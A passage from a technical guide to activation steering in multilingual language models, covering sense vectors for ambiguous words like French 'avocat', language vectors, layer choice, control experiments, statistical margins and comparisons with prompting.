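The researchers added u while the model answered questions in the other language, with examples given in English. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on math problems rose from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 68.2% when the examples were in the language of the question. The published percentages imply about 84 test questions per language, so one answer changes a language's accuracy by about 1.2 points. The researchers chose the layer, strength and token positions separately for each language. They didn't measure which language the model answered in, so the result doesn't establish that u controls the language of its output.

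The vectors also contained some information about the task. Most worked reasonably well on a different task, but in one of the six transfers between tasks, average accuracy fell from about 75% to 48%. To check a vector for *avocat*, a researcher should therefore build u from the same type of sentences used for the sense vector.

If the sense vector v overlaps with u, the researcher can remove the overlap:

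v′ = v − [ (v · u) / (u · u) ] u

Liu and colleagues used the same operation to remove the shared part of a direction. This operation can also remove useful information, so the researcher should test both v and v′. A vector built with the balanced design should have little overlap to remove.

### Separate controls for language and meaning

Gemma 3 12B translates without instructions when Lasnier and colleagues add two vectors, the average output of its attention heads for language and the average output of its attention heads for meaning. They also tested whether the two vectors can come from different translation directions.

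For example, the language vector can come from English-to-French prompts and the meaning vector from English-to-Hindi prompts. The model should then translate into French. Across 20 directions, changing the source of the meaning vector made little difference to translation quality, except for Wolof, which the model writes poorly.

The similarities between the vectors fit this result. Meaning vectors from different translation directions generally had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. Language vectors were similar mainly when their output languages were the same or related, such as Spanish and French.

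Lasnier and colleagues also set the outputs of these heads to zero. Disabling 1% of the language heads made the model switch between several languages within a sentence when it translated from English, but it still wrote English when it translated into English. They suggest that English is a strong default because the training data contains so much of it.

English is therefore a poor language for detecting this side effect. A French vector could disrupt the model's control of its output language, and an English test might not show it. Testing the same vector on German prompts would make a switch easier to see.

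A language vector can also add content associated with the language. In Gemma 3 4B, the words closest to the French language vector included *Quebec* and *France*, while those closest to the Swahili vector included *Tanzania* and *Kenya*. A researcher who adds a language vector to keep the output in French should check that it has not also changed the text's setting to France.

### Choosing a layer

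The layer where a researcher adds a vector affects whether the language or the content changes. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing the layer before any steering test. At each layer, the paper builds a vector for each of 21 languages by subtracting the average for the other 20. It then calculates how strongly these vectors correlate.

The main directions of variation in the table of correlations have sizes λ₁ to λ_N, its *eigenvalues*. The rule compares two numbers:

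f = (largest λ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N)

s = 1 − f

The first, f, measures how much the languages have in common, and the second, s, measures how distinct they are. f would be 1 if all 21 vectors pointed the same way, and 1/21, or about 0.05, if they were unrelated. The rule selects layers where f and s are both close to 0.5, on the assumption that steering the language requires both shared structure, to keep the text fluent, and a clear difference between languages.

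This gives layers 13 to 15 for Llama 3.1 8B and layers 14 and 23 for Gemma 2 9B. To test the choice, the researchers asked for a translation in one language and steered the output into another. Steering at or near the selected layers best balanced producing the intended language with translation quality. When the prompt already asked for the steered language, later layers worked best in Llama and earlier layers worked best in Gemma.

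The rule also helped explain why steering with features from a published set of sparse autoencoders for Llama had almost no effect. The set had no layer where the two numbers balanced. The evidence covers only two models, and the researchers describe the threshold of 0.5 as a practical definition, not a proven optimum.

These layers work best for changing the output language, which a sense vector should not do. They are still a reasonable starting point, because Qian and Scherrer found that content begins to transfer at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, and Liu and colleagues chose layer 15 for the instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues tried only three depths, so their choice doesn't rule out other layers.

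The same calculation could be adapted to sense vectors, although no one seems to have tested this. The researcher would compute LAWYER minus AVOCADO separately in several languages at each layer and calculate f from those vectors. A high f would mean that the direction between the two senses is similar across the languages. With four languages, unrelated vectors give an f of 0.25, so the baseline is 0.25 rather than zero. The best candidate is a layer with a high f, a clear separation between the senses and little overlap with the language vector.

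### When the test language has no matching word

English has no word for *Waldeinsamkeit* that a vector could promote. A vector from German could affect an English text in at least six ways.

| Outcome | Possible English output | Nearest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "at peace, alone among the trees" | Models defined patched concepts in several words |
| Loanword | *Waldeinsamkeit* | EuroLLM left *cultura* untranslated after a patch |
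| Broader term | *solitude* | A patch for *liquor* produced *drink* |
| Wrong sense | *loneliness*, as a painful feeling | A vector for BANK produced the bank of a river |
| Switch of language | A sentence in German | Patches changed the output language |
| No effect | The same text as without steering | Directions for figurative language hardly changed Bengali |

Researchers have observed all six outcomes in the table in related experiments, but not by applying a sense vector across languages. For a sense vector and a missing word, these outcomes are still only expected.

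The Arabic translations that turned *cider* into apple juice involve a real lexical gap, although no one was steering the model. They suggest that a model may substitute a familiar related concept even when a phrase would be more accurate. The patching results also suggest this, since Körner and colleagues found broader terms more often than narrower ones.

The way the researcher builds the vector also affects which outcome to expect. Suppose the vector is the average state for *Waldeinsamkeit* minus the average for *Einsamkeit*, ordinary solitude. If the states add up as hoped, the subtraction removes solitude and leaves mainly the forest and the closeness to nature:

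(SOLITUDE + FOREST) − SOLITUDE = FOREST

With a neutral English prompt, this vector could produce text about trees but not solitude, so the prompt has to supply the solitude, as in "She spent the whole afternoon alone, and she felt". A vector built by contrast with general German text should keep both the trees and the solitude, but it will also contain more that is unrelated to the concept.

A paraphrase may be harder to produce than a single word because the model has to write several words in order. A vector added at every step keeps pushing in the same direction even after the text has mentioned the forest, which could make the model repeat itself. Liu and colleagues added their directions only to the prompt tokens, whereas Lasnier and colleagues added theirs at each generated token. For a missing word, it makes sense to try the prompt alone first, because nothing is then added while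 the model writes the phrase.

If the model uses a loanword, such as *Waldeinsamkeit* in an English sentence, the vector may have transferred the concept or only promoted the German tokens. The rest of the passage can help show which happened. For example, a description of someone enjoying being alone in the woods would suggest that the concept transferred. If the model switches into German, it fails the intended test even if the text has the right meaning, because it hasn't shown that it can express the concept in English.

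*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* uses a score based on whether the output contains a target word. If English has no word for the sense, this score would count a perfect paraphrase as a failure, just like a text that the vector had not changed at all.

### Asking the model for a definition

In one experiment, Dumas and colleagues had the model define a word instead of translating it, so the output language did not need a single word for the concept. The prompt gives several words with their definitions, such as *apple* and a short description of the fruit, and ends with a new word for the model to define.

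The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the last token of that new word with the average state for a different concept, taken from prompts in several other languages. They did this at every layer and let the model continue. If the prompt's own word is *ant* and the patched concept is BOOK, a successful patch should make the model define a book.

The source states came from prompts to translate a concept from one language into another and prompts to define it in a single language. For English definitions, the translation prompts had input words in German, Dutch, Chinese or Russian and an output language of Italian, Finnish, Spanish or Korean. Other tests used definitions in Chinese and French.

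To score a definition, they used a separate multilingual model that turns each sentence into a vector, and compared it with the average vector of BabelNet's definitions. They compared the patched definitions with several alternatives:

- a real definition from BabelNet
- the model's definition when it sees the concept's word in the output language
- its definition when a foreign word for the concept appears in the prompt
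- the word itself in place of a definition

In Llama 2 7B, the patched definitions were about as good as, or better than, those from ordinary prompting. Averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using one. States from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well, so the model seems to form a similar representation of the concept in both tasks. The researchers report the same pattern in other models.

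This is the best available evidence that a model can take a concept from one language and describe it in another. But the concepts were again picturable ones with words in all the languages, not language-specific ones such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, and the model could have identified the usual word before defining it.

A patch for *Waldeinsamkeit* would have to come from German alone, so it would contain whatever is particular to German. The researcher should compare the resulting English definition with what the model writes when the English prompt contains the German word. English texts, including Dumas and colleagues' paper, define *Waldeinsamkeit*, so a model may have memorised a definition tied to the spelling.

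Even a perfect definition would show only that the patched state contains the concept. To test a steering vector, the researcher can ask the model to define English *solitude* and add the difference between *Waldeinsamkeit* and *Einsamkeit* at the last token of *solitude*. The definition should mention being alone even without the vector, and adding the vector should bring in woods or closeness to nature while keeping the definition in English. The researcher should record separately whether each part of the meaning appears, because the two definitions overlap so much that a general similarity score could miss the change.

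## Testing whether the vector changed the sense and nothing else

A French vector that makes a model write about lawyers more often may have changed how the model reads *avocat*. It may also have pushed the text towards law in general, changed the language of the text, or just disturbed the model enough to change its answers. To tell these effects apart, a researcher needs several measurements of the steered text and several other vectors for comparison.

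### What to measure

| Measurement | Example | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Sense in open contexts | *Elle cherchait un bon avocat* ("she was looking for a good *avocat*") | The intended sense becomes more common |
| Sense in fixed contexts | *Il a épluché l'avocat* ("he peeled the avocado") | The sense stays the same |
| Output language | Every prompt | The text stays in the prompt's language |
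| Fluency | Every prompt | No more errors or repetition than before |
| Unrelated text | "The train was late because" | No lawyers or avocados appear |

The prompt contains *avocat*, which can mean "lawyer" or "avocado" in French, so the researcher has to judge the sense from the rest of the text. Two readers who don't know which vector produced a text can label it as lawyer, avocado or unclear. The unclear texts must stay in the total. Suppose a vector ruins 165 of 200 texts, leaving 30 about lawyers and 5 about avocados. The texts about lawyers are then 86% of those with a clear sense, but only 15% of the total.

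When the context already fixes a word's sense, the test should include prompts for both senses. For example, a vector might steer the French word "avocat" towards "lawyer" and away from "avocado". If the prompt mentions peeling an avocat and the vector still makes the model write about a lawyer, the vector is too strong for settling ambiguity, however well it does when the context leaves the sense open. If the prompt already mentions a trial, the share of completions about lawyers can hardly rise, but a fall would show that the vector damages the sense it should favour.

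Perplexity alone can be a misleading measure of fluency, because text that repeats one word is easy to predict. The researcher should also count repetitions and ask readers to rate a sample.

The AxBench benchmark of Wu and colleagues combines three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so fluent text about the wrong thing can't score well. This makes the score useful for choosing a steering strength. But ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give the same score (1.5) as ratings of 1, 2 and 2, so the results should also include the separate ratings.

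### Controls and the explanations they exclude

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance changes the sense |
| A vector for the senses of another word | Any contrast between two meanings has this effect |
| A language vector | A shift towards French changes the sense |
| The sense vector with its sign reversed | The disturbed model falls back on its usual sense |
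| A prompt with the intended sense written out | The prompts or the scoring can't reveal a change |

A random direction is a weak control. In a state with 4,096 numbers, its cosine similarity to any given direction is typically only about 0.01, so it may barely overlap with the directions the model uses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a stricter control. They randomly divide the training examples into two groups, ignoring the labels, and subtract one group's average from the other's. For *avocat*, each group should contain half of the lawyer sentences and half of the avocado sentences. The resulting vector will be short, so the researcher has to rescale it to the length of the sense vector. Making at least 19 such vectors also helps, because a sense vector that is no different from them has at most a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all.

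The other word could be French *moule*, which means a mussel or a mould. A vector between those two senses should not make the "lawyer" sense more common. This control doesn't rule out that the vector being tested pushes the model towards legal topics in general, so the earlier comparison with *juge* ("judge") minus *mangue* ("mango") is still necessary.

French and English texts differ in topic, so pushing a model towards French could change how often it mentions lawyers, even if the push contains nothing about *avocat*. Steering with a language vector tests whether this explains the result.

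Reversing the vector's sign should make the avocado sense more common. If both signs favour the lawyer sense, the model is probably returning to the sense that was more common in its training data. Yang and colleagues used reversal to study side effects, and found that some weak vectors slightly improved scores on tests unrelated to their concept. Reversing the vectors removed or reversed these gains, so the gains depended on the direction, not just on a small disturbance.

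The plain prompt checks whether the test can detect a change of sense. If adding "Here, *avocat* means a lawyer" doesn't change the sense the model uses, or if readers miss the change, then a vector's failure on the same prompts is only weak evidence against the vector.

### A worked example with 200 items

In this invented example, a researcher builds a vector for the lawyer sense from French sentences and tests it in French and English. Each condition has 200 texts, and the table shows the percentage that use the intended sense.

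| | No vector | Random vector | Sense vector | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (construction language) | 40% | 45% | 85% | 40 points |
| English (test language) | 50% | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

The net effect is the sense vector's result minus the random vector's. For two independent groups of n texts with proportions p₁ and p₂, the usual 95% margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

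This gives about 8.5 points in French and 9.6 in English. The French result is good evidence that the vector changes the sense in French more than a random disturbance does. To claim that it acts on the senses of *avocat* and not on legal topics, the researcher also needs the result for *juge* minus *mangue*.

The English result provides no evidence of transfer. With its margin, the effect could be anywhere from about −8 to +12 points, so it may not be zero, but the range excludes anything close to the 40 points in French. The gap between the two net effects is 38 points, with a margin of about 13, so the researcher can say that most of the effect failed to carry over.

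Without the random vector for comparison, the English result would have looked like a success. The rise from 50% to 60% is just larger than the 9.7-point margin of error, so it passes the usual significance test. Scores with no vector are also necessary, as the lack of them in AutoLexSteer's results showed.

These margins assume that the texts are independent. If the 200 texts come from 20 prompts with 10 continuations each, continuations of the same prompt will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the English margin grows to about 23 points.

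Using the same 200 prompts with both vectors can reduce the margin of error. If the two vectors give different results on only 24 prompts, 14 favouring the sense vector and 10 favouring the random one, the net effect is still 2 points, but the margin for paired results is about 5. With independent texts, a margin of 5 points would take almost 750 texts per condition.

### Predicting an unreliable vector

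A vector can work on average and still do the opposite of what the researcher wants on many prompts. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun built mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun made each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions with two possible answers. The vectors worked on average, but they shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. A researcher testing *avocat* should therefore also count the prompts on which the log-odds of the lawyer sense fell.

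Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict how well a vector works. One is *directional agreement*. Each pair of examples has its own difference between hidden states, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between those differences and the final vector. The other is how well the vector separates the two groups of examples. If we project each state onto the vector, the separation is

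d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √[ (variance₁ + variance₂) / 2 ]

For steering, the value along the mean-difference direction matters, because the vector moves the state in that direction. The value along a classifier's direction can be higher, as in the earlier formality example. Higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Comparing lengths gives a quick estimate of agreement, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a shorter vector. The individual differences were about twice as long as the final vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences are equally long, agreement is the length of the final vector divided by the length of one difference, or about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and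 less than 0.25 for the hardest.

But high agreement doesn't guarantee that a vector steers well. Braun also built the vectors from seven types of prompt. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. With *avocat*, if every lawyer sentence begins *il a appelé* ("he called") and every avocado sentence *il a mangé* ("he ate"), the differences may agree mainly because each sense always appears with the same verb. The researcher should vary the verbs and compare agreement only between vectors built from similar prompts.

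Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but similar average effects. So a French sense vector can have a low similarity to the English one and still work in English. Their similarity is a reason to test the French vector in English, but it isn't enough to tell whether the vector works there.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper, reports the same two predictors. All this evidence is correlational and comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. Neither work gives a value of d′ below which a vector will fail, so a low d′ is a warning to collect better examples or try another layer.

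### Steering compared with prompting

In the AxBench scores given earlier, prompting steered better than every representation method. Another language model wrote a quite elaborate prompt for each concept. At layer 20, prompting led the mean difference by about 0.55 points in Gemma 2 2B and about 0.75 in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

Newer methods have since passed prompting on the same benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from its hidden state:

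h′ = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

They learn v, w and b for every layer by training them to reproduce the changes a successful prompt makes to the hidden states. The table lists AxBench scores at layer 20, or for the whole model if a method acts on all layers. HyperSteer is a network that produces a steering vector from a written description.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
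| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Token-specific steering in all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The best method improved by expressing the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant. It also learns from prompts that already state the concept. Success with *avocat* would therefore show that steering can imitate an instruction, but not that French sentences contain a direction for the lawyer sense.

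Simpler methods have improved too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that beats the mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points on AxBench. Prompting still does better on that benchmark, although the new method leads on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Jørgensen and Hansen's sparse autoencoder features came close to prompting, but they tried 20 strengths for each feature and kept the best. They averaged the results for prompting, which has no strength to choose. The highest of 20 noisy scores overstates how well a feature works, so the chosen strength needs to be scored again on new prompts.

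Counting more side effects changes the ranking again. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods in the two Gemma models, using eleven measures of damage to fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other abilities. Any method that changed hidden states and expressed the concept better than prompting also did more damage on average. The token-specific method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points in the larger model, but the damage averaged 0.12 on a scale adjusted to each measure's range.

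None of these comparisons tests a choice between senses. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific, and samples its prompts instead of designing them for each concept. Most of its tasks amount to adding a topic to an answer about something else. We can't infer from a score on such tasks how well a vector would select the intended sense of *avocat*.

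For practical use, a sense vector therefore has to work better than a short prompt. One that does worse can still help researchers study how the model represents the sense, provided it passes the other controls.

### Whether the model uses the direction

Two senses can be easy to separate along a direction that has little influence on the later layers. One way to check is to turn a hidden state slightly towards the vector and measure how far the states near the end of the model move. If a is the direction of the original state and b is the part of the vector perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1, the new state is

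h(θ) = |h| (a cos θ + b sin θ)

If an activation is turned towards another direction while its length stays the same, any response comes from the change of direction. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, small turns towards random directions had little effect. Turns towards mean differences, such as from English to Mandarin or from male to female, had a strong effect at much smaller angles. Sparse autoencoder features mostly behaved like the random directions. In Qwen, the internal response was strongest at about 20 degrees, close to the angle that produced the most Mandarin output (about 80% of tokens).

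A strong response shows that later layers are sensitive to a direction, but not that they process it as the lawyer sense. These experiments also changed very early layers, where a model may not yet have separated a word's senses. At later layers, the difference from random directions was smaller, though still clear. For *avocat*, the researcher should use the layer chosen for steering and compare the sense vector with both the shuffled vectors and *juge* minus *mangue*.

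The opposite test removes the direction. The researcher takes French sentences in which *avocat* clearly means a lawyer and subtracts the part of each state along v. If the model then loses the lawyer sense, but keeps it when the researcher removes a random direction instead, the model depends on v for that sense. If the sense survives, v may still be one of several directions the model uses to represent it.

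### Side effects in other languages

Yang and colleagues chose the strength of their concept vectors in English, then also tested the vectors with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B as changes from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The first number in each cell is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

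| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Token-specific steering in all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

The mean difference expressed the concept just as well in the other languages, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A researcher who measured only the concept would wrongly conclude that the vector transferred perfectly. None of the study's 15 measures covers output language, so some of the gain may come from text that switched to English.

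Steering can also make languages more similar inside a model. Sundar, Williamson and colleagues studied this in *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) by changing neurons instead of adding a vector. In three models, they found the neurons whose activity best identifies a language, such as Spanish, and fixed each one at its average value for that language. This usually made the models write more in the chosen language. It also reduced the average cosine distance between the final-layer states of 22 languages, from 0.72 to 0.19 in Aya 8B and from 0.85 to 0.56 in PolyLM 13B.

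The models also became better at matching sentences in the chosen language with their translations. The median gain was 32% in Aya, 14% in Bloom 7B and only 0.5% in PolyLM. But as the researchers held more neurons fixed, perplexity rose, meaning the models predicted text less well.

Greater similarity after an intervention is poor evidence that two languages share a meaning, because adding the same vector to every state can also make the states more similar. For example, two perpendicular states of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a vector of length 2 that is perpendicular to both raises their similarity to 0.8 without changing the difference between them. Matching sentences to their translations is a better test, because the added vector brings the states of the wrong sentences closer too. To find out whether French and English share the lawyer sense, the researcher should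 compare their states before steering.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No effect in French | Noisy examples, or the wrong layer or strength | Measure agreement and d′, then try more sentences and other layers |
| An effect in French but not in English | The direction is specific to French, or the English test is too weak | Try an English vector and a plain prompt on the same English items |
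| Random vectors work as well | General disturbance | Lower the strength and use more random vectors |
| *Juge* minus *mangue* works as well | Topic steering mistaken for sense steering | Rebuild the vector with crossed topics, such as a judge eating an avocado |
| Both signs favour lawyers | The model falls back on its usual sense | Steer towards the avocado sense at a lower strength |
| English text turns into French | The sense vector contains a language vector | Subtract within each language, or remove the overlap |
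| "Lawyer" rises but "attorney" does not | The vector promotes one word | Score all the accepted answers and ask for a definition |
| Lawyers appear in unrelated text | The vector is too strong or too general | Lower the strength and steer only at the ambiguous word |
| A good average, but many items move the wrong way | The examples don't share one direction | Group the items by context and inspect the failures |
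| A classifier separates the senses, but steering fails | The model may not use that direction | Turn states towards it, remove it, and try the mean difference |
| The text becomes repetitive | Too much strength, or steering at too many tokens | Lower the strength or steer only the prompt |
| The plain prompt fails too | Unsuitable test items or scoring | Rewrite the items and check the labels by hand |
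| A *Waldeinsamkeit* vector adds trees but not solitude | The subtraction removed part of the concept | Change the contrast and score each part of the meaning separately |
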